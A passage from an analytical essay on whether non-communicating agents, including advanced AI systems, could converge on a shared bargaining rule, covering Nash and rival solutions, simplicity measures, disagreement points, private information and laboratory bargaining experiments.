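His evidence is that the Nash rule has more support among economists, including far more papers on it. He calls the argument informal and admits that the number of papers may reflect a founder effect, since Nash is more famous and published first.

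The founder effect seems a serious problem. Economists learn the Nash rule from one another, so thousands of papers may all go back to one discovery, and Kalai and Smorodinsky published their rule 25 years after Nash. Independent discoveries would be better evidence of convergence. Zeuthen's theory of concessions independently reached the same outcome twenty years before Nash, but Zeuthen and Nash had much of their mathematics in common. Treutlein's claim is also limited to agents similar to humans, whereas a canonical rule would have to attract every sufficiently capable agent.

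People who know the literature still look for other rules. *Gains from trade* describes a hypothetical trade between a single slug and a galactic republic through a wormhole, and finds neither the Nash rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule quite satisfactory. Treutlein discusses another rule, by Stuart Armstrong, but does not favour it, because it can leave an agent worse off than if there were no deal.

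More capable agents would agree on a rule only if some result still unknown to us showed why one set of axioms was better. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would presumably need no human help with bargaining mathematics. But that mathematics includes uniqueness theorems for all the rival rules, and an agent that could easily derive them all would have little reason to favour the one it derived first.

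AI systems could also get a shared rule from us. *why are we so complacent about ai hell*, a LessWrong post, suggests that people could put bargaining solutions and Schelling points into public training data for later AI systems to use. This deliberate founder effect might work well among systems that learned from the same text, but they would agree because of their shared history, which agents elsewhere would not have.

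### A Schelling point for the galaxy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes of a "Galactic Schelling Point" for fairness in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate, but if one defects once, it gets 14 and the other gets 9. Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should refuse the 9, because otherwise others would never offer it more. He would accept less than he considers fair only if the other agent also got less than it would under the deal he considers fair.

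If agents follow this policy, claiming too much leads to a loss, and settling for too little encourages others to exploit you. Yudkowsky concludes that everyone has an incentive to be fair.

The incentives may keep agents at a fair division once most of them recognise it, but they don't determine which division that is. If most agents thought equal fractions were fair, the same policy would penalise anyone who used the Nash rule to demand more. Yudkowsky acknowledges that there is no canonical way to split utilities evenly. He assumes a "magical" definition of fairness, hoping that a good account of how to use one might reveal what it should be. His example is symmetric, so all the main rules give both agents 12 and he doesn't have to choose between them.

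*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* explains in more detail how simplicity could lead strangers to agree. It asks how a very diverse population of civilisations would answer a moral question if they all knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. Suppose the question is whether stealing is good or bad. It is easy to see why a civilisation would need norms against stealing, and hard to imagine one that flourished while endorsing it. Each civilisation can expect the others to notice this, which makes "bad" an even safer answer.

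The essay similarly concludes that most civilisations would probably call mutually beneficial trade good. But Alice and Bob could agree on that and still not know whether Bob should give 1.2, 1.5 or 2 units. A division of gains has a continuum of possible answers and short arguments for several of them, while the moral questions have two possible answers and a short argument for one.

Short arguments can also mislead. In one of the essay's examples, 10% of the population answer "good" for a simple reason, 20% answer "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% answer "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. Someone who knew only the simple reasons might wrongly guess that most people answer "bad". Similarly, an agent that picks the simplest rule it knows may fail to match agents who have found a better argument for another rule.

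A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay doubts that even "stealing is bad" would stand out to everyone. Some advanced agents might find it easier to replace a failing agent with a new copy than to help it, and might rarely use the concept of stealing. Bargaining rules have the same problem, since a formula looks simple only to agents who already use its concepts.

### Measuring simplicity

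The usual way to make "simplest" precise is to choose a programming language and define a rule's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Computer scientists call this Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov.

A rule's complexity depends on the language, but only up to a constant. If we have a program in one language and want to run it in another, we can write an interpreter for the first language in the second and put it in front of the program. The interpreter has the same length whatever program follows it, so changing languages adds at most that length to a rule's complexity.

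A constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a large data file, but a bargaining rule may take only a few dozen bits to describe, so the constant can easily exceed the difference in length between two rules. We could even design a language that gives any rule we choose a one-symbol name.

We can see the effect by counting symbols in formulas instead of writing programs. Let *u* and *v* be the agents' gains over disagreement, and let *m* and *n* be the most each could gain. Let *p* and *q* be the fractions *u* ÷ *m* and *v* ÷ *n*, and let *t* be the rate at which *q* falls as *p* rises along the Pareto frontier. The expression min(*u*, *v*) means the smaller of *u* and *v*, and maximising it in the running example makes them equal.

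The table gives each rule in three notations. In two of them, an agent maximises the expression shown, and in the other it looks for the point on the frontier where an equation holds. The counts leave out brackets and commas.

| Rule | Maximise, starting from gains | Maximise, starting from fractions | Solve on the frontier, starting from fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (Nash) | *u* × *v* (3 symbols) | *p* × *q* (3) | *q* = *t* × *p* (5) |
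| Sum of scaled utilities | *u* ÷ *m* + *v* ÷ *n* (7) | *p* + *q* (3) | *t* = 1 (3) |
| Equal fractions (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | min(*u* ÷ *m*, *v* ÷ *n*) (7) | min(*p*, *q*) (3) | *p* = *q* (3) |
| Equal split of the gains (egalitarian) | min(*u*, *v*) (3) | min(*p* × *m*, *q* × *n*) (7) | *p* × *m* = *q* × *n* (7) |

No notation has a single shortest rule. The product ties with the equal split when we start from gains, and with the sum and equal fractions when we start from fractions. If we solve equations instead of maximising, the product is longer than both the sum and equal fractions.

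One advantage of the product is that its formula is equally short whether we start from gains or from fractions, because the Nash rule is scale-invariant. The equal split is as short in the first column only because its formula leaves out the exchange rate between the agents' utilities. If we count the symbols needed to specify that rate, the product is the shortest rule in that column.

But a similar adjustment can make equal fractions the shortest rule. In the last column, the product and the sum both use the slope *t*, which an agent would have to define if its language had no symbol for slopes. A defender of the Nash rule could object that fractions need defining too, since they depend on each agent's best possible gain. That dispute would be about which concepts a language should have built in, and counting symbols cannot settle it. If the language could also describe the resource itself,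 "half each" might be shorter than any of these formulas, although it is not a bargaining rule in the usual sense.

A small difference in description length can make one rule seem far more likely than another. A common way to turn lengths into probabilities is to halve a rule's weight for every extra bit. In a language with 16 symbols encoded at equal length, each symbol takes 4 bits, so four extra symbols divide the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. An agent that started from gains would consider the equal split 65,536 times as likely as equal fractions, while one that started from fractions would reverse those odds. Each would be almost certain that the other had rejected the rule it was actually using.

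Agents could also disagree about what to measure. Treutlein's argument covers both simple rules and plausible axioms, but these do not always go together. The main axiom behind the Perles–Maschler rule takes one sentence to state, but the rule requires measuring lengths along the frontier. Treutlein finds Lensberg's stability axiom intuitive but its mathematical formulation quite technical. Counting axioms might favour the Nash rule, since Moulin derived it from only two, but the count depends on how much each axiom includes.

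### Expecting the other agent to use the same measure

Even if Alice had a perfect measure of simplicity, it would help her only if she expected Bob to use it too. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* gives an example. You and a friend have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but have not said where. If the phone network fails citywide and you both know it, you might both go to the Eiffel Tower. But if the only problem is that you lost your phone, your friend may have sent directions and be waiting somewhere else. The Eiffel Tower is equally famous in both cases, but in the second your friend may not be guessing where to meet.

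Bob might choose a rule because he thinks it is fair, or because it was the first he learned. To converge with him on the simplest rule, Alice has to expect him to choose by simplicity, to measure simplicity as she does, and to expect the same of her.

The agents could try to solve this by choosing the simplest measure, but which measure is simplest depends on the language used to describe them. Choosing the simplest language raises the same problem again. In practice, agents with enough in common can stop at an obvious choice, as the friends do in Paris. But then their agreement depends on what they share, not on reasoning alone.

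The essay is more optimistic because it predicts that small advantages will grow. Once one answer is visibly a little more likely than the rest, everyone who wants to match has a reason to choose it, which makes it much more likely. But this works only if everyone sees the same answer as most likely. If Alice's notation favours the product and Bob's favours equal fractions, the same reasoning would make each more confident in a different rule. The essay allows for something like this when it says that support for an answer may level off among those who recognise a particular argument for it.

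Conflicting interests could make this worse. The friends in Paris don't care where they meet, but in the running example A does better under the scaled sum and B under equal fractions, so each has a motive to regard the notation that favours it as the natural one. If A then demands 0.75 of the resource under the scaled sum and B demands 0.38 under equal fractions, their demands total 1.13 and both get nothing.

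### How strongly is one choice evidence of another?

Agents who reason superrationally also need to know how strongly their choices are linked. Before Alice adopts the Nash rule for Bob's sake, she must estimate how much more likely he is to use it if she does than if she does not. There may be no correct answer, so even capable agents might not agree on this estimate as they would on the digits of pi.

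Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that know each other's code but cannot predict each other's output with certainty. If Alice uses the Nash rule, someone with enough computing power could check whether Bob does too. It is much less clear what would determine how Bob would have acted if Alice had chosen differently. Alice's program has only one output, so this question assumes something mathematically impossible, like asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true if the second digit of pi were a 9. We cannot calculate the answer because the assumption contradicts the mathematics we would use.

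Agents can still have opinions about such questions. They develop rules of thumb by predicting things they can check, then apply those rules to choices that nobody makes. Two agents could therefore agree about all the mathematics they can check and still disagree about how strongly their choices are linked.

For example, Alice might consider committing to the Nash rule but decide against it because she thinks Bob would respond badly. Bob thinks he would have cooperated. Since Alice never makes the commitment, neither of them learns anything that would correct their beliefs. They could keep missing the same opportunity without either making a prediction that turned out false.

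Treutlein describes a related difficulty that arises because each agent is trying to work out what the other would do. An agent cannot first settle its beliefs about the other and then choose the best action, because it already has to make some choices while forming those beliefs.

Capable agents might still end up with similar rules of thumb. If a small set of methods predicted mathematics much better than any others, every sufficiently capable agent might find it and use it for unrealised choices too. This is most plausible in easy cases, since almost any sensible method will predict that an exact copy of an agent does the same as the original. It is less certain for agents with very different designs. Prediction may keep improving gradually as an agent adds methods, without all agents sharing a core set. As programs become more complex, the number of ways they could interact may also grow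 much faster than the number of predictions agents can test.

Agents in contact have other ways to reduce their disagreement. They could pool their methods, test them on problems that none of them cares about, and keep those that predict best. An agent could also sometimes cooperate at random, which might reveal that others are willing to reciprocate but could also disrupt cooperation that already works. Neither approach helps agents who choose once and never learn what happened.

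Programs that prove things about each other can cooperate without guessing, but an agent that does not already work this way must still estimate how others would respond before deciding whether to adopt such a program. Competition might favour agents whose beliefs help them cooperate. But most of that pressure would come from dealings with neighbours, and beliefs that work well with neighbours may not work for strangers who never interact.

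Capable agents might still converge, especially if they had a strong interest in doing so. But we cannot assume that they would agree about how their choices are linked just because they agree about mathematics.

### What simplicity can justify

Simplicity makes many rules unlikely. A weighted Nash rule that gives A 0.432 of the bargaining power contains a constant that another agent would have little reason to choose, as does a rule that gives nine tenths of the resource to whichever agent is less averse to risk. Most languages not designed to favor such rules would have shorter descriptions for maximizing the product or sum of the agents' gains, or for giving the agents equal fractions. An agent can reasonably give these few simpler rules most of the probability.

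The agent must then decide separately what to demand. Suppose A and B each think the other will use the product with probability 0.5, equal fractions with probability 0.3 and the scaled sum with probability 0.2. In the running example, these rules would lead B to leave A with 0.667, 0.618 or 0.75 of the resource, respectively.

| A's demand | Probability that B leaves enough | A's expected utility |
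|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 1 | 0.618 |
| 0.667 | 0.7 | 0.467 |
| 0.750 | 0.2 | 0.150 |

A's best demand is 0.618, even though the Nash rule is the most likely. A should demand 0.667 only if it is at least 93% sure that B will leave that much. By the same reasoning, B should demand a quarter of the resource, because that guarantees a utility of 0.5, while demanding a third has an expected utility of 0.46.

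The two demands are compatible and use 87% of the resource, so a short list of likely rules can be valuable even if it does not identify a single rule. If A had also thought that B might demand 0.9, A's only safe demand would have been 0.1. But this deal depends on each agent expecting the other to follow one of the rules exactly. If A foresaw B's caution, it would demand 0.75 instead, and if B foresaw A's, it would demand 0.38. If both did this, their demands would again add up to 1.13.

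## Would an agreed rule be enough?

If A and B both use the Nash rule, they can still make incompatible demands, because the rule's result depends on its inputs. Each agent has to decide what would happen without a deal, which outcomes are feasible, and what the other agent knows and believes. Since they cannot negotiate, they have no chance to compare their answers, and a canonical rule would help them only if their inputs also matched.

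### What happens without a deal?

In the running example, both agents get 0 if they fail to agree. Suppose B could instead get a utility of 0.2 on its own. The Nash rule then maximises *x*(√(1 − *x*) − 0.2), and A's share falls from 0.667 to 0.580. B values this fallback only as much as 4% of the resource, but it raises B's share from 33% to 42%.

If A doesn't know about B's fallback, A demands 0.667 and B demands 0.420. The demands add up to 1.086, so A gets nothing and B gets its fallback of 0.2. If A instead thinks B has a fallback when B has none, the agents leave 8.6% of the resource unused.

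Agents who know all the facts may still disagree about which outcome to use as the disagreement point. Treutlein points out that evidential cooperation involves no talks that could break down, so it is unclear what "no deal" means. The most obvious candidate is no cooperation, where each agent pursues its own aims. Nash proposed another in 1953, the pair of best threats, where each agent picks the fallback that would most improve its position in the eventual deal.

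In Alice and Bob's trade, the two candidates for the disagreement point are the same, because the worst that either can do to the other is to keep everything. They differ in a game that Treutlein describes, in which two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 3 each if neither does. The second player can also cut the first player's utility from 3 to −3, but doing so lowers its own utility by 1. If the disagreement point is no cooperation, the Nash rule gives each player 4. If it is the pair of best threats, the second player gets 4.75 and the first gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get without cooperation.

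The first player cooperates in both deals. The second player always cooperates in one deal but only a quarter of the time in the other. So a first player who thinks threats are irrelevant will still end up with 2.5 if the second player thinks they matter.

Treutlein doubts that threats should count, because rational agents should refuse to give in to them and silent agents cannot announce them. But he acknowledges that if imagined bargaining is relevant to silent agents, imagined threats might be too.

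With more than two agents, even "no cooperation" is ambiguous. In another of Treutlein's examples, a third agent gets 15 if the other two each pursue their own aims. If those two cooperate with each other, each gets 8 instead of 5, and the third agent gets only 5. The third agent's fallback could reasonably be either 15 or 5, and no feasible deal gives it 15 while giving the others 8 each.

### Which outcomes count as feasible?

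The Nash rule is less sensitive than some of its rivals to disagreement about the feasible set. Suppose A thinks that B's utility cannot exceed 0.6, while B knows that it can. Under the Nash rule, their demands are still compatible because the cap does not affect the outcome. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A would demand 0.781 and B would demand 0.382, which are incompatible because they total 1.163. Rationality may not require IIA, but IIA has a practical advantage for agents who cannot communicate, since they need not agree about options that the rule would not select.

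The agents do need to agree about the options the rule might choose. In the earlier test where new options improved the frontier, an agent who knew about them would aim for (1, 0.7), and an agent who did not would aim for (0.75, 0.75). If only A knew, A would demand 1 and B would demand 0.75, and they would get no deal. The agents also need to agree on whether they face one problem or two, because settling in stages changes A's share under the Nash rule.

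Lotteries make the feasible set convex, but agents without a shared coin can each toss only their own. Separate coins are enough if the utilities the agents produce for each other add up, as Alice's and Bob's contributions do. Otherwise, the feasible set may not be convex.

Without a shared coin, the Nash rule can give two answers, as it does in the Battle of the Sexes. If the two people meet, the one whose favourite place it is gets 3 and the other gets 2. If the disagreement point is that each goes alone to their own favourite place and gets 1, the gains from meeting are 2 and 1, and their product is 2 at either place. With a shared coin, they could each gain 1.5 on average, for a product of 2.25. With separate coins, they can do no better than 2, so the two places tie. Nash's argument for a single best outcome fails here because it requires the point halfway between the two meeting outcomes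 to be feasible. The two people could use a further rule to break the tie, but they would have to agree on that rule as well.

### What does each agent know?

So far, we have assumed that A and B know each other's preferences. When agents have private information, bargaining theorists divide each agent into types, one for each thing it might privately know or want. The Nash rule then has at least two extensions.

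Harsanyi and Selten proposed a rule in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). It raises each type's expected gain to the power of that type's probability, then maximises the product. One attractive consequence, Treutlein notes, is that dividing one type into two identical ones does not change the outcome.

Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, derives a different extension from three axioms. One is a version of IIA, and another, probability invariance, generalises scale invariance. The third replaces symmetry with what Myerson calls random dictatorship. Roughly, if it would be efficient for the agents to toss a coin for the right to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the result should count as a solution. The extension resembles the earlier argument from an imaginary currency. It converts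 the agents' utilities at suitable rates of exchange and requires that every type expect as much from the deal as from an equal split of the converted total.

The two extensions can give different answers even in a simple case. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) describes a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier who must divide a future profit. As with A and B, the manufacturer values money linearly and the supplier's utility is the square root of its payment, so the Nash rule would give the supplier a third of the profit if both knew how large it was. But only the manufacturer knows whether its components are old or new, and only the supplier knows whether its chip is. Each thinks the other's part is equally likely to be old or new. Both facts will be public by the time they divide the money, so they can make the payment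 depend on them.

| Components | Chip | Profit ($ million) | Supplier gets a third | Supplier gets under Harsanyi and Selten | Supplier gets under Myerson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old | New | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New | Old | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| New | New | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Giving the supplier a third of the actual profit is inefficient because its payment depends on the manufacturer's components, a risk the manufacturer could remove at no expected cost to itself. Both extensions remove this risk, but Myerson's also pays the supplier more for a new chip. If the firms used different extensions, they would disagree by half a million dollars in every case, even though both could say they were using the Nash rule.

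De Clippel and colleagues argue for Myerson's version. In their model of negotiation, each side proposes a contract and then decides whether to insist on it and risk having no deal. Under fairly mild conditions, if the agreements they study approach an efficient limit as this risk shrinks, that limit is one of Myerson's solutions. This rules out Harsanyi and Selten's version wherever the two differ.

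Silent agents should give this argument less weight. They may never learn each other's private information, so nothing would stop a supplier with an old chip from claiming the payment meant for a new one. Myerson's original solution deals with this by allowing only arrangements in which no agent gains by lying, but silent agents would then have to agree on which arrangements meet that condition. Myerson's solution is also not always unique.

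Both extensions normally assume a common prior: the agents start from the same probabilities, and their beliefs differ only because they have learned different things. Without one, Harsanyi and Selten's formula no longer has a single set of exponents. De Clippel and colleagues show that rescaling each agent's utilities according to its own beliefs converts a problem with different priors into one with a common prior. This extends their results to such problems, but an agent can do the conversion only if it knows the other's beliefs. Different priors also change which deals are efficient. For example, splitting the money equally whatever happens is efficient for two equally risk-averse agents under any common prior, but if their priors differ, they could both expect to gain by adding a bet.

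A model of Treutlein's indicates how much beliefs can matter. A large population contains two kinds of agents with different aims. Each agent has one unit of resources, and spending *r* on an aim produces √*r* of utility for the kind that holds it. If every agent thinks that any other has a 50% chance of sharing its aims, then under the Nash rule each spends half its resources on the other kind's aims and expects 41% more utility than without cooperation. If every agent puts that chance at 80%, each spends only 6% on the other kind's aims and expects to gain 3%.

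Suppose that agents of the first kind believe 50% and agents of the second kind believe 80%, and that each assumes the other kind's beliefs mirror its own. The first kind gives half its resources and gets 6% of the second kind's in return. By its own estimate, it ends up 5% worse off than if nobody had cooperated, even though everyone applied the Nash rule correctly.

### One outcome, several ways to produce it

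Even agents that apply the Nash rule to identical inputs may not know what to do, because the rule selects a pair of utilities and several pairs of actions may produce it. In Treutlein's example, each agent chooses an amount of utility for itself and an amount for the other. The two amounts must add up to 1, but one can be negative. If both agents get 0 without a deal, the Nash outcome is (1, 1). They can reach it if each produces 0.5 for both, or if each produces 2 for itself and −1 for the other. But if the first agent produces 2 for itself and −1 for the other while the second produces 0.5 for both, the result is (2.5, −0.5), and the second agent is worse off than with no deal.

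The example has a weakness, since agents who could produce so much for themselves would not be left with 0 without a deal. A slightly different case avoids this. Suppose each agent has one unit of a resource that is worth 1 to whoever ends up with it. Each can also gain 0.1 by polluting, which costs the other 1. If they do not cooperate, both keep their units and pollute, and each gets 0.1. The Nash outcome gives each of them 1, which requires that neither pollutes. They can either both keep their units or both send them to each other. But if the first agent keeps its unit and the second sends its own, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0, less than the 0.1 it would get without a deal.

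Treutlein proves that this problem disappears if the agents' contributions add up and the feasible set is strictly convex, meaning its boundary has no straight stretches. Each efficient outcome can then come from only one pair of contributions. Alice and Bob's trade meets both conditions. If contributions add up but the frontier has a straight stretch, mismatched contributions still produce an efficient outcome, though one agent may gain at the other's expense. If contributions do not add up, a mismatch can also make the outcome inefficient.

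Treutlein expects such cases to be rare, because they require both agents' individual frontiers to have straight stretches with exactly the same slope. When they do occur, he thinks a simple choice, such as an equal split, could serve as a Schelling point. In the pollution case, keeping one's own unit may be obvious enough to serve as one.

### Do small differences matter?

A defender of the Nash rule can reply that the agents' inputs only need to be similar. The rule is continuous, so a small change in the feasible set or the disagreement point shifts the chosen outcome only slightly. Treutlein takes this to mean that the rule is in some sense robust to mistakes about the problem.

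This is a good reply when a mismatch does not destroy the whole deal. Under the Nash rule, Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob's aims and Bob spends 3.15 on Alice's. Suppose Bob has 6 units instead of 5, and Alice does not know. Alice still spends 1.85 units, but Bob now spends 3.78. Alice gets 11.94 and Bob gets 4.03. No deal that gave Bob as much could have given Alice more than 11.95, so the mistake wastes almost nothing. It does change the division, because if Alice had known, she would have got 11.57 and Bob 4.21.

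In the demand game, a tiny difference between the agents' estimates can ruin the deal. If A thinks B's fallback is 0 and B thinks it is 0.01, their demands add up to 1.004 and the deal fails. If their estimates are equally likely to differ in either direction, their demands will clash half the time, however small the errors are. Continuity still helps if the agents know how large the errors could be. For example, if the fallback is actually 0 and neither estimate is off by more than 0.01, they can avoid a clash by each demanding less than the rule prescribes, by 0.4% of the resource.

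However, many of the differences described above are not small. An agent who uses no cooperation as the disagreement point may be solving a very different problem from one who uses the best threats. The same is true of agents who choose different extensions of the Nash rule for private information.

A small change in the agents' estimates can also reverse the actions a rule requires, even when the utilities it chooses change continuously. Suppose that, in the pollution case, each unit is worth 1 to its owner and 1.01 to the other agent. The Nash rule then requires both agents to send their units. If each unit is worth 0.99 to the other agent, both should keep them. The chosen utilities are almost the same in the two cases, but the actions are opposite. If the first agent estimates 1.01 and the second estimates 0.99, the first sends its unit and gets nothing back. This can therefore happen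 even when the agents' frontiers have different slopes, if the slopes are close enough for the agents to disagree about which is steeper.

When the feasible set is not convex, a small change in utility can switch the chosen outcome. In the Battle of the Sexes, if the first person's utility from meeting at their favourite place rises from 3 to 3.01, the product of the gains there rises to 2.01, which breaks the tie in that person's favour. A similarly small change in the second person's utility would break it the other way.

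*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) analyses a similar problem in the game of chicken. Each agent sees the payoffs with a small random error and plays its part in whichever equilibrium appears to have the highest total payoff. The agents use the same rule, but a quarter of the time each concludes that the other should swerve, and they collide. Smaller errors do not make a collision less likely, because only the direction of each error matters. Clifton suggests a remedy that requires communication. The agents report their versions of the game to each other and play by the average, unless the reports differ so much that one agent is probably lying.

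## What do people and AI systems choose when they face the problem?

Since the 1970s, economists have tested bargaining rules in the laboratory, usually by asking pairs of students to divide a small sum of money. These experiments can show whether people who face the same problem settle on the same division, but not which rule is rational.

### People who can talk

In *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974), Nydegger and Owen gave each of thirty pairs of male students one of three tasks. Ten pairs had to agree on how to divide a dollar. Another ten did the same, except that one player could get no more than 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. The players sat face to face, and a pair that failed to agree got nothing.

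The table gives the first player's money and then the second's, in cents. The predictions assume that both players value money linearly.

| Task | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian, in cents | What all ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a dollar | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| First player limited to 60 cents | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Chips worth 2 cents and 1 cent | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

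Nydegger and Owen concluded that the players obeyed IIA but violated scale invariance. Their evidence for IIA is rather weak, because people who always split money equally will obey it even if they have no view about unchosen options.

A defender of scale invariance could reply that money is not utility. Roth and Malouf's 1979 experiment, described in their 1982 paper *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, avoids this problem. Each pair of players divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, and the two players could have different prizes. If we set the utility of winning at 1 and of not winning at 0, 40 tickets have a utility of 0.4, whatever the prize is and however the player feels about risk. The Nash rule therefore gives each player 50 tickets.

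In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. In the eleven pairs where both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got an average of about 35 more tickets than the other player. Equal expected winnings would have required a difference of 50. In the eight pairs where each player knew only their own prize, the average difference was less than 3. Knowing the other player's prize does not change the utility of a ticket, so no rule that uses only utilities can explain why this knowledge changed the division.

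The players who did not know each other's prizes might have been following the Nash rule or just splitting whatever they could see. Roth and Malouf tested this with 46 new pairs who divided chips. In some games, the first player gave up two chips for each one the second received, so the first could have at most 150 chips and the second at most 75. The Nash rule gives them 75 and 37.5 chips, a difference of 37.5. But when the players knew only the value of their own chips, they mostly took equal numbers, and the average difference was between 2 and 7.

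A similar experiment from 1981 expressed the prizes in chips that players could later exchange for money. Telling players how many chips the other could win had almost no effect, but telling them what the prizes were worth in money did have an effect. Crawford suggests that people share a ranking of kinds of equality, with equal money first, then equal lottery tickets, then equal chips, and that they use the highest-ranked one their shared information allows. In a third experiment, one player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually didn't reveal them, and most of the $5 players settled for half of the tickets.

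Between 8% and 33% of the pairs in these experiments failed to agree, even though they could send each other messages. Failures were most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one idea of equality, or when each was unsure what the other knew. Agents who cannot communicate are likely to be in both situations.

People do not follow the egalitarian rule when it is wasteful. In one of Roth and Malouf's games, one player could have at most 60 tickets and the other at most 30, and neither limit affected the other. The egalitarian rule gives both players 30, but only one of 19 pairs chose this, while 17 chose 60 and 30.

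*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports a larger test with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Each pair could chat by computer and had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned the players real money. The twelve versions of the task differed in how many eggs each player's hens laid, how heavily one player's earnings were taxed, and how many hens each player would have without a deal.

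When the players' positions were identical, 86% of pairs in Paris and 93% in Tokyo split the hens equally. When one player's hens laid twice as many eggs, that player usually took 50 hens and the other took 100, so both earned the same. Navarro and Veszteg found support for efficiency, symmetry, IIA and individual monotonicity, but not for scale invariance. A rule can satisfy the first four together, but not all five.

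Some people even accepted less than they could have had without a deal. In one version, the first player's hens laid two eggs each and the second player's laid one. Without a deal, they would have had 90 and 30 hens, earning 180 and 30 units of money. The Nash rule gives them 210 and 45. The egalitarian rule gives them 200 and 50, so that both gain the same amount from the deal. The most common agreement gave both players 100. Just over half of the agreements in this version left a player with less than they would have earned without a deal.

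On average, the deal-me-out rule came closest to the agreements. It splits the money equally unless this would leave someone worse off than having no deal. In that case, that person gets what they would have had without a deal, and the other gets the rest. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules predicted the agreements poorly.

### People who cannot talk

People also favour equal shares when they cannot communicate, but other clues can lead them to choose unequal ones. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a 1992 experiment by Mehta and colleagues. Two players held four cards each, and the four aces were worth £10 together but nothing separately. Each player named a share of the £10 without communicating, and both got what they asked for if the total was no more than £10. Since neither player could earn anything without the other's aces, the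 number of aces each held did not change the bargaining problem.

The number of aces players held affected their demands. When both players had two aces, 95% of them asked for £5. Among players with one ace, 48% asked for £5 and 33% asked for only £2.50. Among players with three aces, 52% asked for £5, 24% for £6 and 12% for £7.50. If we pair players with one ace and players with three at random, at least 17% of the pairs ask for more than £10 in total and get nothing.

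Even a small conflict of interest can make a clue useless. In a 2008 study by Crawford and colleagues, two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they made the same choice. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two randomly paired players would match 64% of the time. In another version, one option paid the first player $5 and the second $5.10, and the other option reversed these amounts. In that version, 52% chose X and the expected rate of matching fell to 38%, below the 50% that tossing coins would give. When the larger payment was $10, the expected rate was 47%.

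If 10 cents can have this effect, a small advantage in simplicity may not be enough to make agents choose the same bargaining rule when each would prefer a different one. People do not always find efficiency obvious either. Bett and colleagues offered silent players a choice between an option that gave one player 7 and the other 6, and an option that gave both players 6. Only 60% chose the first option, although it left neither player worse off. At that rate, two players would make the same choice just 52% of the time.

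Players coordinate much better when something sets one of them apart. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, a match gave one player 600 points and the other 200, and the players preferred different matches. The match that favoured the first player occurred 19% of the time, but this rose to 62% when that player chose first, even though the second player did not learn what the first had chosen. This fits Schelling's view that rational players will accept a smaller share if a clue favours the other player.

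Practice can also help. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, had sixteen groups of twelve people play a silent demand game for lottery tickets. They chose a feasible set in which four rules give clearly different outcomes:

| Rule | First player's tickets | Second player's tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 |
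| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Largest total | 9.9 | 2.1 |

As in Nash's 1953 model, demands slightly beyond the frontier could still succeed. In ten practice games, computer opponents steered each group towards one of the four outcomes. Each group's members then played forty games against each other, changing partners and taking both roles.

The steering worked for all four rules at first, but groups steered to the egalitarian outcome or the largest total did not stay there. Groups ended up close to an equilibrium of the game. Because players could make demands only in tenths of a ticket, the game had a range of equilibria that included both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes, so the experiment could not distinguish between those two rules.

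These results are much more favourable to the Nash rule than those of the experiments in which players could talk. The groups abandoned equal gains even though a ticket was worth the same in both roles, which made equal gains easy to recognise. But the players could see the latest demands of their possible partners and adjust their own over dozens of games. Agents who choose once and never see what others chose cannot learn this way.

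### Do people and language models prefer the product or the sum?

Researchers can also study these rules by asking people to judge a compromise between others. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to choose among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one example, one proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, while another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

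When the product and sum rules favoured different options, 54% of responses matched the product rule's option if people saw only the numbers. With charts, between 67% and 76% did. The sum rule's option got between 11% and 18% of responses in every condition, below the 33% expected from guessing.

It is less clear that people were responding to the product itself. Every gain in these scenarios was 1, 51 or 101, so the rules could favour different options only when the option with the largest sum left some group with a gain of 1. People may have been objecting only to that. But Moore and colleagues found the same preference when they drew the gains from the whole range between 1 and 101. People also preferred the option with the largest product to the one that maximised the smallest gain, so concern for the worst-off group does not fully explain the result.

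The study does not test scale invariance, because all the groups' gains were in the same unit. The participants also had nothing to gain from a proposal and no need to match someone else's choice. Their answers show what outsiders think is a good compromise, which may differ from what the participants would demand for themselves.

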